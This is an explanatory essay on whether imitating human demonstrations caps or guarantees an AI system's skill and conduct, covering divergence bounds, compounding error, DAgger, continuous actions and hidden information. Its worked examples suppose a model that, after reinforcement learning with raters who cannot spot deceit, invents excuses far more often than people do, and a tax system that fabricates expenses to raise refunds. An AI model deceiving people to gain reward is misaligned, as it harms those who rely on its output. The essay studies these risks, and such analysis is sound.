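# Is matching human demonstrations a ceiling or a floor for AI alignment?

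## Learning from human demonstrations, and what "ceiling" and "floor" mean

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers have used it to drive cars, fly helicopters and control robot arms, and developers of chat assistants use it to turn a raw text predictor into something that answers questions. Its appeal is practical, because a person can easily show a robot how to grasp an object, while designing a numerical score that would produce the same grasp can be hard (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that systems for object recognition, translation and transcription also copy human labellers, translators and transcribers, although people in those fields do not normally think of the work as imitation.

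Human performance would be a ceiling for a system trained to imitate people if the system could never do better than the people it copies, and a floor if it could never do worse. Whether either is true depends on how closely the system copies them, where people use it, and how developers change it afterward.

### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

The demonstrator is the person or group whose recorded behaviour the system learns to reproduce. Most technical papers use the word "expert" instead, which can mislead because, as Foster and colleagues stress, their expert may follow any policy, good or bad. A demonstration is a record of the situations the demonstrator met and the action they took in each.

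A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of situations and actions. The number of steps in a trajectory is the horizon, H. A reward is a number attached to each step that measures how good the action was. A trajectory's total score is the sum of its rewards, and a policy's average score, usually written J, is the average of that total over all the trajectories the policy might produce. In imitation learning, the learner is given only the demonstrations, not the rewards, and the hope is that a policy that copies the demonstrator well will score about as well as the demonstrator.

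Language models are a convenient running example. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good answer: apologize, give a reasonable explanation, and promise a new date. Here the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trajectory is the complete answer. The environment only appends each chosen token to the text, which makes language a much simpler setting than a road or a kitchen.

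Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from such data, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a language model. At each token of a recorded answer, the model receives the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the demonstrator wrote. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and the process repeats over the whole collection.

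### Why predicting the next token is matching a distribution

Nothing in that procedure mentions distributions, yet it amounts to matching one. Write p(y) for the probability that the demonstrator gives answer y to some prompt, and q(y) for the probability that the learner gives it. The average log loss is the sum over all answers of −p(y) log q(y). Adding and subtracting log p(y) inside the sum splits it in two:

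−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how varied the demonstrator's answers are. The second is the KL divergence from demonstrator to learner, KL(p‖q), which measures how badly the learner's distribution predicts samples from the demonstrator's. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes in its version of this derivation that the entropy does not depend on the learner's parameters. Training can therefore lower the average loss only by lowering the divergence. This also holds when the loss is computed token by token, because the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the token losses therefore add up to the divergence between whole answers.

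The divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. That requires the learner's class of policies to contain the demonstrator's policy, an assumption called realizability. It also requires enough data and an optimizer that finds the minimum. Zeng and colleagues point out that finding the minimum is not guaranteed for neural networks.

Training reduces KL divergence, but total variation distance is easier to relate to consequences. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) explains that being close in total variation is equivalent, up to a factor of two, to having close average scores on every reward between 0 and 1. If learner and demonstrator are within ε of each other in total variation, their average scores on any such reward differ by at most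 2ε. Conversely, if the learner falls short by at most ε on every such reward, the total variation distance is at most ε. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance (Pinsker's inequality), so success at next-token prediction also keeps the learner's average scores on these rewards close to the demonstrator's.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers instead of a demonstrator's. The model writes an answer, a scoring function rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT as a special case of RL in which the samples come from the teacher and every token earns the same positive credit. This form of imitation therefore cannot give the wiser sentences in a demonstration more credit than the rest.

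For language models, the usual RL objective, as Zeng and colleagues give it, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model to a base policy, typically the model that SFT produced. The penalty keeps the model close to its imitative starting point, and a smaller β lets it move further away. Fully optimizing this objective gives the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as systems of this kind. Pure imitators are now the exception among leading models, so the interesting guarantees are those that still hold after further training.

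### An exact match is floor and ceiling at once

Suppose the learner copies the demonstrator perfectly, choosing each action with the same probability as the demonstrator in every situation the demonstrator can reach. Both start from the same distribution of situations, so their first actions have the same distribution. The environment responds to both in the same way, so their second situations also have the same distribution, and the argument repeats up to step H. Each trajectory therefore has the same probability for the learner as for the demonstrator. Every event is a set of trajectories and every average score is an average over trajectories, so event probabilities and average scores are also the same for both.

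Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call the difference in average score between demonstrator and learner the imitation gap, and observe that under a perfect match it must be zero whatever the unknown reward happens to be. The last clause matters most. The equality covers scores that nobody has thought to write down, including how often the system lies or breaks something. A perfect copy can do no better than its demonstrators on average and no worse, on any scale whatever. (A single answer may of course be better or worse than a typical human one, just as human answers vary among themselves.)

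Real systems depart from this case. To see how much can change, suppose that 70 per cent of demonstrators writing the late-assignment email apologize and give the true reason, 25 per cent apologize without giving a reason, and 5 per cent invent an illness.

| Reply | Demonstrators and exact copy | Imperfect copy | Exact copy, temperature 0.5 | Exact copy after RL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reason | 70% | 60% | 88% | 53% |
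| No reason | 25% | 30% | 11% | 19% |
| Invented illness | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 28% |

The imperfect copy lies twice as often as the demonstrators, even though it is statistically close to them, with a KL divergence under 0.03 nats and a total variation distance of 0.10. Small errors like these can also grow over a long task, when a mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations never covered.

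In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on thousands of traces in which experts searched the web, judged the results thin and searched again. Given a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma interprets this as a limit of imitation, which teaches the look of a behaviour without the judgment behind it. But the experts did search again, so the model failed to match them on the step that mattered and fell below the floor rather than reaching their ceiling.

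Lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates a model's choices on the options it rates most probable, has the opposite effect and nearly eliminates the invented illness. The table applies this setting to whole replies, whereas real models apply it token by token. Lowering the temperature helps here only because lying is rare. If 60 per cent of the students had invented an illness, and 30 and 10 per cent had given the other two replies, the same setting would have raised the share of lies to 78 per cent.

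In the last column, the raters cannot tell that the illness is invented and find that reply the most persuasive, so the scoring function gives it 1 and the others 0. The model now lies more than five times as often as the students do, even though the penalty still penalises departures from a perfect copy of them. With β at 0.25, it would lie in 74 per cent of its replies.

The guarantee can fail when circumstances change, even if the model stays the same. Each student wrote one email to a professor they knew. A system that sends such emails for thousands of people faces situations no student faced, and matching the students perfectly in the old situations doesn't determine how it behaves in the new ones. The students could also have knocked on the professor's door, which a text model can't do.

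### Skill and conduct

The email example mixes two scales, skill and conduct. Skill is how well a system does the task, which here means whether the professor grants the extension. Conduct is whether it avoids deceit, harm and rule-breaking along the way. Formally, both are scores on the same trajectories, so a system that matches the human demonstrations exactly gets the same scores as the humans, but one that matches them inexactly can be close to the humans on one score and far from them on the other.

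Suppose a system learns to prepare tax returns from the files of ordinary accountants. It finds only the deductions they find, so their skill is its ceiling. A few of the accountants sometimes made up expenses, but the developers removed those returns from the training files. The system therefore makes up expenses less often than the profession does, which puts its conduct above the floor. If the developers then train it further to maximize refunds, it may find lawful deductions that every accountant missed, but it may also find that inventing expenses increases refunds.

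The training loss treats the two scales alike, but the order of the terms in the KL divergence affects them unevenly. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* splits the divergence according to whether an answer belongs to some chosen set, and shows that dropping something the demonstrators do carries a large penalty. By that formula, the penalty is at least 0.26 nats for a learner that cuts a habit found in 5 per cent of demonstrations to one answer in ten thousand. It can be as little as 0.01 nats for a learner that does something no demonstrator ever did in one answer out of a hundred. The objective therefore strongly favours keeping the demonstrators' vices and only weakly discourages adding a rare new one. One odd answer in a hundred hardly matters for skill, which people usually judge by averages, but it may matter more than anything else for conduct if that answer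 is disastrous.

### Whose behaviour counts as human

Where a "human-level" floor or ceiling sits also depends on which humans are being imitated. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the expert as any number of proficient agents taken together, so the expert may be one surgeon or a thousand drivers. An exact copy of a group would score the group's average, which is a lower ceiling than its best member would set and a higher floor than its worst would.

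A claim that a language model behaves as humans do is incomplete without specifying which humans, since they can include most of the people who have ever posted text. Pre-training, the stage before SFT, uses the same log loss on documents from across the internet, totaling more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. The distribution it approximates includes textbooks and scams, and much of it was never meant to show anyone how to behave. SFT then narrows the target to selected answers. As Zeng and colleagues note, these answers are sometimes written by a large language model, in which case the model being trained imitates a model's imitation of humans.

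Many researchers hold that imitation limits skill. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot learning, treats demonstrations as an upper bound on what the learned policy can achieve. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating humans likely cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. Another familiar claim is that imitation makes AI safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not wipe out humanity, because a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of any human.

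*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts a version of both the floor and ceiling claims, saying that imitating safe humans has safety benefits but that there is no reason to expect the imitator to be more capable than they are. The claims are compatible because both assume a faithful copy, but this is a problem for anyone who wants a system more capable than its demonstrators and at least as safe. Such a system has to differ from them in skill while behaving at least as well, and log loss does not distinguish differences in skill from differences in conduct.

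## Theory: what a close match guarantees over a long task

An exact copy scores the same as its demonstrators, but a learner with a limited number of demonstrations can usually only come close. What a near match guarantees depends on the measure of closeness, especially on whether it compares single actions or whole trajectories.

### From closeness to scores

Let p(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory τ, q(τ) the probability that the learner does, and G(τ) the trajectory's total score, which lies between 0 and R. The gap in average score is then

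J(demonstrator) − J(learner) = Σ [p(τ) − q(τ)] G(τ)

Take the trajectories that the demonstrator produces more often than the learner. Over these, the differences p − q add up to the total variation distance, TV, because this is the event on which the two distributions disagree most. Over all other trajectories the differences add up to −TV, since both distributions sum to one. The gap is therefore widest when every trajectory the demonstrator favours scores R and every other scores 0, or the reverse, which gives

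|J(demonstrator) − J(learner)| ≤ R × TV

This halves the 2ε that Ciosek's result gave for scores between 0 and 1. It also limits how far the learner can score above the demonstrators, as well as below them. If the demonstrators average 30 points out of 100 and TV is 0.02, the learner averages between 28 and 32. The bound holds whether or not the demonstrators are competent or honest. If the score is the percentage of truthful replies, then with the same TV the learner's percentage stays within two points of theirs, however low theirs is.

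The difficulty is that TV here compares whole trajectories, while engineers usually measure how often a learner gets a single action wrong.

### How small slips add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a learner's errors on single actions can reduce its performance over a whole task. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner picks a different one with probability e, averaged over the situations in the demonstrations. Over H steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most eH. The two behave identically until they first disagree, so their trajectory distributions are at most eH apart in total variation. If each step is worth up to one point, the whole task is worth up to H points, so the learner's expected loss is at most eH², a bound that quadruples when the task doubles in length.

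In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain informally where the square comes from. They assume that slips are independent and that one slip ruins everything after it. The first slip comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1) and loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this probability by the number of steps lost, then summing over t, gives an expected loss of at most eH², or H if that is smaller.

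An error rate of e = 0.001 per step would look excellent on a held-out set of demonstrations. But the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent, over 100 steps, and about 63 per cent over 1,000. If one slip ruins the rest of the task, the learner loses an average of about 5 steps out of 100 and 368 out of 1,000. If it recovers immediately from each slip, it loses an average of only 0.1 steps out of 100 and 1 out of 1,000.

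*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports the effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A simple controller learned from the screen image to copy a person's steering on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. Extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the controller that copied it often got stuck against obstacles and had no example of how to get free.

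### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels for the situations the learner reaches. Training starts with ordinary demonstrations. The learner then runs, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. A new policy is trained on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where only the previously predicted letter fed back into the next prediction. DAgger raised accuracy there from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

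With the extra labels, e is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues bound the total loss by starting with the demonstrator in control of the whole task and handing one more step to the learner at a time. Each handover adds to the loss only if the two would act differently at that step. If one wrong action adds at most u when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the total loss after all H handovers is at most u × e × H.

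The loss therefore grows linearly with the horizon if u stays constant as the task gets longer, a condition called recoverability. For a driver who drifts towards the verge, u is small because the driver can steer back, but going over a cliff loses everything that remains, so u is about H and the bound is eH² again. The guarantee also requires some policy in the learner's class to fit all the accumulated labels well. Finally, the method has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes, which is harmless in a game that puts the kart back on the track but can cause harm on a road. Imitators that ask for help before acting are a different approach, for settings where mistakes can't be reset.

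### When the squared term is unavoidable

Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a learner with error rate e loses on the order of eH². The example does not prove that a learner with plenty of data must have such an error rate, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves it perfectly from a single demonstration. They therefore asked how much any method must lose, given n demonstrations.

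Their setting has K possible situations, and the demonstrator's choice in each may differ from step to step. For any learning method, they construct a task on which the average loss is at least of order KH²/n. This holds even if the demonstrator never acts randomly and the learner can query the demonstrator during n runs of its own. In a situation that never came up in training, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess adds loss for the rest of the run. Behaviour cloning achieves the same order of loss, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case.

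Knowing how the environment responds to actions does help. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this case copies the demonstrator wherever the data cover the situation. Elsewhere it chooses actions to match how often the demonstrator visits each situation. This reduces the loss to order KH^1.5/n for a demonstrator who does not act randomly, although no method can get below order KH/n.

### Counting whole trajectories instead of single slips

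Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning does not inherently make error grow with the square of the task's length. Their analysis starts from the log loss. The losses on single actions add up to the loss on the whole trajectory, so minimizing them is maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution of trajectories.

Statisticians have long had guarantees for maximum-likelihood estimates, in terms of the squared Hellinger distance:

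D² = Σ (√p(τ) − √q(τ))²

Let |Π| be the number of policies the learner can choose from, and suppose that the demonstrator's policy is one of them (realizability). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n demonstrations,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

For a demonstrator who never acts randomly, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss in average score is at most 4R × D². This gives a final bound of 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, in which the horizon does not appear.

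The proof counts the trajectories that contain any disagreement between the learner and the demonstrator. The fraction of such trajectories is the same whether one follows the demonstrator and checks what the learner would have done, or follows the learner and checks what the demonstrator would have done, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. Moving from the training situations to the learner's own therefore adds no error.

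This explains how the result can be consistent with compounding error. Suppose two learners each get 0.1 per cent of actions wrong in a 1,000-step task. One makes errors independently at each step, so 63 per cent of its trajectories contain at least one. The other gets every step wrong in one trajectory out of 1,000 and none wrong in the rest, so it loses at most one step on average. Because their error rates on single actions are the same, Ross and Bagnell's bound has to allow for the worse learner. Foster and colleagues directly bound the fraction of trajectories that contain an error.

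The amount of data needed depends on whether the learner uses the same parameters at every step. In the table, L is the logarithm of the number of policies in the whole class, and L₁ is the logarithm of the number available for one step. The entries give the order of the loss for a demonstrator who never acts randomly.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
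| Total score at most R | R L / n | H R L₁ / n |
| Up to one point per step | H L / n | H² L₁ / n |

The lower right entry, which is Rajaraman and colleagues' case, still grows with the square of H, because a learner with H separate policies has H things to learn and each may be worth up to H points. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, applies the same weights at every token, so it belongs in the left column, provided that longer tasks do not also require a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues also prove that the H/n in that column is the best possible in general. On some tasks, a loss of that order is unavoidable even for a learner that can query the demonstrator and recover easily from mistakes.

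This guarantee depends heavily on realizability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when realizability fails, error can again grow with the horizon.

Randomness in the demonstrator also weakens the guarantee. People do not act identically every time, and it takes thousands of observations to tell a demonstrator who turns left half the time from one who turns left 51 per cent of the time. For such demonstrators, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is of order σ√(L/n), where σ measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices affect the score and is at most R. Cutting the loss to a tenth then takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many. With one point per step, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H² even when all steps share parameters, and no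 method, interactive or not, avoids this in general. The number grows only linearly with H if no single choice, good or bad, can change the outcome by more than a fixed amount.

The experiments broadly support the theory, though under favourable conditions. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on recordings of neural-network demonstrators, varied H, and rescaled the scores so that longer tasks were not worth more. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the gap between imitator and demonstrator stayed about the same as H rose from 50 to 500. The gap shrank slightly on the Atari game BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more actions to learn from, and grew slightly in a simple driving game.

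In the text experiment, a small GPT-2 model learned to close a string of open brackets in the right order, scoring 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here the gap between the model and its demonstrator widened as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings need a more complex policy, and they show that a rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity rose with length. This is consistent with the bound, but it means the loss can grow with the horizon in practice even when the formula does not depend on it. Each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, which ensured realizability, and none of the demonstrators was human.

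### Continuous actions

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why it matters that steering angles and joint torques, unlike words and button presses, don't come from a finite list. If the demonstrator turns the wheel by exactly 10 degrees and the learner turns it by 10.001, a measure that only checks whether actions are equal counts this as a complete miss. Even when a learner's average numerical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, its rate of exact agreement can stay at zero. The Hellinger distance to a demonstrator who never acts randomly then stays at its maximum, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee gives no useful bound.

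Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks of H steps in which the error in operation is at least of order 1.05^H times the error on the demonstrations, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The error grows this much even though the demonstrator acts smoothly and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. This happens because the data are consistent with two possible systems, and the way of acting that keeps one stable makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the demonstrations.

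This lower bound covers learners that choose each action smoothly from the current state, perhaps with some fixed noise. It doesn't cover action chunking, a common technique in robotics in which the policy commits to several actions before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth in error if the system is stable without feedback. In a different setting, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that error can grow as 2^H for a policy that sees only the current state, against a bound of order (k+1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions. At H = 100 and k = 10, chunking reduces the factor from about 10^30 to about 10^10, which is still too large to be a useful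 guarantee.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error. The data therefore have to change, and Zhang and colleagues change them by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions as they are carried out, so that the recordings include the corrections that follow. This provides much of the benefit of DAgger without further questions to the demonstrator. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses another option, rounding actions to a finite grid, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

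The steady results on Walker2d do not strictly confirm Foster and colleagues' theorem, because Walker2d has continuous actions and its demonstrator did not act randomly. But they do show that exponential growth is a worst case and does not usually occur in cloned robot controllers.

### Where asking the demonstrator still helps

Foster and colleagues' result that interaction cannot help in general depends on counting a fully labelled trajectory as one unit of data. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels instead, because a person who corrects a learner need not label every step of a run. Their variant of DAgger uses one label per run and updates the policy immediately. If such a label costs C times as much as one recorded action in an ordinary demonstration, interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, that is, when recovering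 from a mistake loses little of the total score at stake. On several simulated-robot tasks with 1,000 steps, the method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

Interaction helps even more when the recordings contain accidental errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting where a random action replaces the demonstrator's intended one with probability η at each step, and the learner should match the intended behaviour. Learning from recordings alone can then require a number of demonstrations that grows as (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps in the task. With 1 per cent noise, that factor is about 3 at 100 steps and 24,000 at 1,000. If the learner can instead ask the noisy demonstrator what to do in situations the learner reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially with H.

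They tested this on a small transformer that added 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. With a clean demonstrator, cloning learned fastest. With a 20 per cent error rate per token, cloning learned nothing useful, while their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. The main theory assumes that the learner knows the noise rate and what the noise looks like, which it rarely would in practice, though they relax this assumption for demonstrators whose intended actions are not random. Cloning still matches the noisy recordings here, but it falls short because the goal is to do better than the recordings.

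### Events that the demonstrators never cause

For conduct, it matters how often an imitator might do something its demonstrators never do. The squared Hellinger distance gives a direct answer. Let A be a set of trajectories that the demonstrators never produce, such as those in which a system deletes a customer's database. For each trajectory in A, p(τ) = 0, so its term in D² is (0 − √q(τ))² = q(τ). The terms for A therefore add up to the learner's total probability of causing the event, and the other terms cannot be negative. Hence

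q(A) ≤ D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

This bound uses Foster and colleagues' definition of the distance. Sriraman and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the sum, so under their definition q(A) is at most 2D².

Suppose the log term is 1,000. With one million demonstrations, the bound guarantees only that the imitator causes the event in at most 0.2 per cent of trajectories, which would allow 2,000 deleted databases in a million uses. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one in a million takes two billion demonstrations. The log term can also be far larger than 1,000. If every possible setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, the log term is about 11 billion, and the bound doesn't fall below 100 per cent until there are more than 22 billion demonstrations. This count surely exaggerates the log term, since many settings produce nearly the same policy, but it is hard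 to establish by how much for a large network.

These figures are limits on what the theorem can guarantee, and the true rate may be far lower. Direct testing can establish a tighter bound with less data. About three million independent trial runs without the event would show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below one in a million, provided the trials resemble real use and testers can recognize the event and let it happen without unacceptable harm. The bound from demonstrations similarly covers only tasks and environments like those in the recordings.

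The guarantee is stronger for events that the demonstrators never cause. For events in general, Rohatgi and colleagues give a bound in terms of D rather than its square. With the same million demonstrations, this bound allows the imitator's rate of truthful answers, for example, to fall about 4.5 percentage points below the demonstrators' rate.

If the demonstrators do cause the event, with probability p, an inequality in Foster and colleagues' paper limits the imitator's rate to 2p + D². With a million demonstrations, this limit is 0.22 per cent for a harm found in one demonstration out of 10,000, and just over 10 per cent for a harm found in 5 per cent of demonstrations. In the second case, more demonstrations would bring the imitator's rate closer to 5 per cent rather than to zero.

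## Theory: when the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does

The guarantees for a close match assume that the learner could act as the demonstrators do if it had enough data. Three things can prevent this. The learner may reach situations the demonstrators never met. It may be unable to perform some of their actions, as when a slow robot arm copies a quick human hand. The demonstrators may also have acted on information the learner does not receive. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns, while the learner's dataset contains only images.

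Demonstrations do not determine what the learner does in situations that nobody demonstrated. A learner that cannot take one of the demonstrators' actions cannot match them exactly, and its closest match may be useless. A learner that lacks information the demonstrators had can choose each action exactly as often as they do and still score far worse.

### Situations the demonstrators never met

A cloned policy's mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations, as happened to the kart that fell off its track. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) measures how unfamiliar these situations are by dividing how often the learner reaches each situation by how often the demonstrators do. The largest of these ratios is C. If e is again the error rate on the demonstrations and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause, cloning loses at most the smaller of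 C × u × e × H and e × H².

With 1,000 steps worth a point each, e = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 20, the limit is 20 points. If the learner can reach even one situation that the demonstrators never enter, C is infinite and only the other limit applies, which is the full 1,000 points. Demonstrators who occasionally make mistakes and recover are therefore more useful than flawless ones.

Spencer and colleagues show that when C is finite, a simulator can replace further questions to the demonstrator. Engineers run the learner in the simulator to see which situations it reaches, then give more weight to the recordings from those situations. Under suitable assumptions, the loss then grows only in proportion to e × H. They suspect that C is finite in many real tasks. Popular benchmarks turned out to be easier still, since plain cloning solved them once the policy class was flexible enough. Good benchmark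 results are therefore weak evidence that an imitator can handle unfamiliar situations.

A simulator does not help when the world changes and creates situations that are in neither the simulator nor the recordings. Matching the demonstrators provides neither a floor nor a ceiling in those situations.

### Actions the learner cannot carry out

In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano discusses a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat's main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do. For example, it would not scheme to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place.

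He thinks several obvious objections have answers. The user can operate the system by remote control, so that human and machine outputs have the same format. If people are clumsy at the controls, the system can imitate a person working with another AI that handles the basic motions. The system may also use a planning algorithm to predict which plan a person would follow.

He considers it a serious flaw that most realistic machines cannot exactly match human performance in any rich domain. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95 per cent of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5 per cent. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can fail just as a person does. The table compares three robots with the person. The KL columns give the divergence from robot to human, in nats, first if people never stack slowly and then if they do so once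 in a million trials.

| Robot's behaviour | Success rate | KL, humans never slow | KL, humans slow once in a million | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | 95% | infinite | 13.1 | 0.95 |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | infinite | 13.8 | 1.00 |

By KL divergence, the robot that always fails is the closest match to the person. Christiano adds that it is also the most likely to do the same thing as the person and the hardest to tell apart from the person. Its total variation distance from the person is the same as that of the robot that succeeds exactly as often as the person, so a guarantee based on total variation does not help choose between the two robots.

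The KL columns put the two distributions in the opposite order from training. In the training order, the divergence is infinite for every robot because none can stack quickly, so the log loss cannot rank them. If engineers delete the quick stacks from the data, only failures remain, and the log loss is also lowest for a robot that always fails.

Let S be the set of behaviours the learner can carry out, and p(S) the share of the demonstrators' behaviour that falls in S. The closest match in the table's sense copies the demonstrators within S and multiplies every probability there by 1/p(S). Its divergence is −log p(S), which is −log 0.05 = 3.0 for the robot. If people stack slowly once in a million trials, the closest match succeeds in 0.000001/0.050001 of its trials, or about 0.002 per cent. It would succeed half the time only if people stacked slowly as often as they failed.

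The same multiplication applies to dangerous behaviour. If p(S) is 5 per cent and people make a dangerous movement in one trial out of 1,000, a robot that can copy the movement makes it in one trial out of 50. The robot's rate of harm is then 20 times theirs, even though it only does things that people also do.

Christiano concludes that training a system to imitate a person provides no guarantee that it "won't do anything I wouldn't do". The outcome depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet. He would not want the guarantee anyway, because it would rule out the slow, successful stack, which the person never does. The obvious alternative is to maximize a score, either for the outcome or for how well a rater thinks the actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this sensible but still wants to repair direct imitation, because maximization also has problems.

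Cohen, whose paper with Hutter argues that advanced imitators would probably be safe, has replied that approximately optimal sequence prediction is still a usable objective. He accepts that an imitator with too little data or a poor approximation could fail as the robot does, but argues that a good predictor learns whatever human behavior it can. In his view, asking it simply to solve the task amounts to hoping for another way to make AI safe.

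This reply applies better to language models than to robots. A language model can give every token some probability, so its divergence from human writers stays finite, and better prediction reduces it. But a model that can output any token may still be unable to work out which tokens make a correct proof. It can then lower its loss by producing text that resembles a proof, which is a milder version of the robot's failure.

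### Information the demonstrators had

Christiano expected little trouble when the human knows more than the system, because the system can still predict the human's behaviour from whatever sensor readings it has. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this goes wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, but the recordings omit what the expert knew. They show each box being opened half the time, with a prize inside every time.

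The best prediction is therefore to open either box with probability one half, and an imitator that does so opens each box as often as the expert does. However, it finds the prize only half the time, while the expert always finds it. The total variation distance between their trajectories, including what is in the box, is also one half, so the bound from the previous section holds. More recordings would not improve the result, because they do not tell the imitator which box holds the prize, and no policy without that information does better.

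The imitator also becomes wrongly certain that it has found the prize. In the recordings, the expert always opened the box with the prize, so after choosing a box the model predicts a prize with probability 1. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action made without knowing where the prize is, and leaves the probability at one half.

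The mistake can reinforce itself over a longer task. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a machine with several levers, one of which is correct throughout a session. Suppose there are five levers, and the expert knows the correct one and pulls it 95 per cent of the time. The learner sees only a signal after each pull, and the signal is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and the signal is negative.

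The expert pulls the correct lever 76 times as often as any particular wrong one. A cloned learner treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, so the pull counts 76 to 1 in favour of that lever, while the negative signal counts only 4 to 1 against it. Combined, these favour the lever 19 to 1 over each alternative, so the learner will probably pull it again, and each repetition strengthens the error. In one experiment by Swamy and colleagues, also with five levers, the cloned learner was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 steps and was right in only one session in five.

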